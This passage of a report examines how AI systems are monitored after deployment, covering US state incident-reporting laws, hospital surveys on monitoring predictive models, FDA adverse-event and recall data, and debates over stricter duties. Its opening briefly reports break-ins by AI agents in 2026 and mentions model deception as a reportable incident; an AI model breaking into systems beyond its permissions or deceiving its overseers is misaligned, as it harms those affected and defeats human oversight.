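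California's law on the most powerful AI models took effect in January 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large companies can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Losing control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, although some kinds of deception by a model also count. Most of the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which injured nobody as far as anyone knows, probably did not qualify.

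New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

AI companies have made several voluntary commitments at the White House since 2023, and many organizations voluntarily follow NIST's risk framework, but no regulator can fine a company just for breaking such a commitment.

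### What hospitals report doing

In 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their predictive AI after introducing it, according to a widely quoted figure in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The figure comes from an American Hospital Association survey, which *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes in more detail for the US health department.

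The association surveyed hospitals between April and September 2024, and 2,253 non-federal acute care hospitals (51%) responded. Among hospitals that gave a clear answer, 71% used predictive AI in their electronic record system. The 1,587 users were asked what share of their models they had monitored or evaluated after introducing them:

| Answer | Share of hospitals that used predictive AI |
|---|---|
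| All or most models | 58% |
| Some or a few models | 20% |
| Did not know | 18% |
| None (the remainder) | About 3% |

Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 58% monitored most or all of their models, and many of the other 42% monitored some. Of all hospitals, including those without predictive AI, about 41% monitored most or all of their models.

The 18% who did not know are perhaps the most worrying group. The association had asked for answers from the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the models, there may well be nobody to respond to an alarm.

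The survey also set a low bar for monitoring. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals estimated the share of their models they had evaluated with their own data, including through monitoring after introduction. Chang and colleagues give no figures on how often hospitals measured performance, what they measured, or what they did about a bad result. A hospital could have counted a model it checked once, a month after installation, the same way as a model it checked every week.

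The true rate of careful monitoring is probably lower than 58%. Huang and colleagues warn that managers may overstate what their hospitals do. Hospitals that did not respond were also more often small, rural and independent. Both analyses give extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as whether a hospital has a data scientist. In *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), the American Hospital Association welcomes the high rate of evaluation but acknowledges that its depth varies.

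In *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of models that hospitals had put into use and found that few of the studies described ongoing monitoring. Hospitals may monitor without publishing, but most of the studies came from large academic hospitals, which are better equipped to monitor than other hospitals usually are.

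Hospitals also have much more to monitor than they did in 2024. In the 2025 survey, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was writing notes from recordings of doctors' conversations with patients. The 58% figure covers only predictive models, so it doesn't show how many hospitals check those notes for mistakes.

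### What incident reports and recalls miss

Regulators can also learn about faults from reports of harm, but very few such reports exist for AI devices. Afdideh and colleagues cite a study in which Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database for 2010 to 2023 and found 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices, an average of just over one per device in up to 14 years. The devices may be very safe, or people may rarely recognize and report errors. The database is not enough to tell which, partly because it does not record how often people used each device.

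Gradual decline is especially hard to report. Suppose a hospital has 500 sepsis patients a year, and its model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The model now misses 150 patients instead of 100, but each one looks like the patients it has always missed. A doctor who sees one of these cases has no reason to think anything has changed. Babic and colleagues point out that distribution shift is not itself an adverse event, so the reporting system has no place for it.

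In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which suggests that many devices reached the market with faults that better testing could have caught. The study can't show how many devices got worse later, because a company recalls a device only after somebody notices a problem.

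Many of the prediction models in hospital record systems have never gone through FDA review, so their failures may not appear in either count.

### Why the gap persists

Rao and colleagues give several reasons, drawn from workshops and a literature review, why organizations monitor less than they might. These are the views of practitioners and researchers. Nobody has measured how much each obstacle contributes, but they reinforce one another.

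Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, but no agreed thresholds exist. One reason is that the right threshold depends on the use, since an error rate that is fine for scheduling appointments could be disastrous for choosing a drug dose. Some participants also said they couldn't build one monitoring tool for several uses because teams calculate their measures differently. Afdideh and colleagues complain that American and European rules for medical devices don't supply thresholds either.

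An organization that has set a threshold still needs labels to check the system against it, and these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants mentioned the cost of computing, human reviewers and staff who understand AI, and one said that vendors had no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers would pay for them. A hospital can see the price of such a feature immediately, but the benefit is harder to see because it consists of harmful errors that were prevented.

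Responsibility is also split between the developer, which understands the model, and the hospital, which has the patients' outcomes. A developer may not know how people use its model unless customers tell it, and privacy law or a contract may prevent customers from sharing records. Article 72 does not fully solve this, because it requires providers to analyze data that "may be provided by deployers", according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*. What a provider learns about its own system could therefore depend heavily on its customers' cooperation.

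Hospitals have the same problem internally. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group or person accountable for evaluating it, often a committee and department heads. Having several people check a model can be safer than having one, but each may assume that another is doing it. According to Huang and colleagues, the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, and these hospitals would not know whom to call when a model failed.

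Government oversight is divided too. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a US system in which different agencies handle devices, health record software, payments and privacy, and none oversees hospital AI from approval through everyday use.

Organizations have little reason to disclose what they find. A company that publishes a fault risks lawsuits and lost customers, while a competitor that never looked for faults has none to publish. Participants in the NIST workshops said that much of the relevant information was proprietary and that companies lacked incentives to report incidents. They also worried that public incident records depended too much on news coverage. Laws that set a reporting deadline without meaningfully requiring companies to look for faults can make this worse, because companies can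 avoid the legal work of reporting by not looking.

### Would heavier duties help?

One objection to stricter rules is that small hospitals could not follow them well. Suppose a hospital treats 50 patients with sepsis in a year and its model flags 40 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The hospital would have to hire people to measure sensitivity and could still miss a serious decline in it.

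This is a good argument against giving every hospital the same duty, but a weaker one against monitoring in general. If 20 such hospitals sent their results to the vendor, the range would narrow to about 77% to 82%. Vendors are in a good position to collect these results, since 80% of hospitals that use predictive AI get at least some of it from the company that makes their record system. The vendor would also have to compare hospitals, because a model can fail at one hospital even when its average performance is good. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, did much better in some health systems than in others.

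Small firms have a similar complaint, and the European Commission proposed the Omnibus after its consultations found problems that could jeopardize the Act's introduction. The Act already makes some allowances. Monitoring under Article 72 must be proportionate to the risk, and some companies can build on their existing monitoring systems. Article 73 limits double reporting where other EU laws impose equivalent duties. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives critical infrastructure as an example.

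A more serious objection is that rules may produce paperwork instead of measurement. A provider could write an excellent monitoring plan and learn almost nothing from it. Compliance can even delay measurement. One NIST participant described months of waiting for approval of studies that were officially exempt from the usual review of research on people. Unclear rules add to the work. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) warns that companies and authorities will struggle to judge consistently what counts as a serious incident, so a cautious company may report everything and a less scrupulous one very little.

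Regulators would probably do best to require results as well as plans. They could ask for a model's latest sensitivity, the number of labelled cases behind it, the threshold the company chose in advance, and what the company did when sensitivity fell below it. Companies might then choose easy thresholds or improve the reported number without making the system safer. Occasional outside audits of randomly chosen cases would make that harder but would add to the cost.

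Heavier duties could also delay tools that save lives. Amusa and colleagues describe COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, that was associated with a drop of 1.9 percentage points in the in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients. The study compared periods before and after the model was introduced, so other changes may explain part of the drop. But if the benefit is real, a rule that kept such a model out of hospitals for a year would lead to deaths that it could have prevented.

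The same review describes a warning score at two Duke University hospitals that produced 175,357 alerts in a year. Nurses ignored 86% of them, and the score had no detectable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Hospitals could have spent years paying for that system, believing it helped. Researchers found both results by following patients after the systems went into use, so requiring such follow-up while allowing early adoption would avoid much of the delay.
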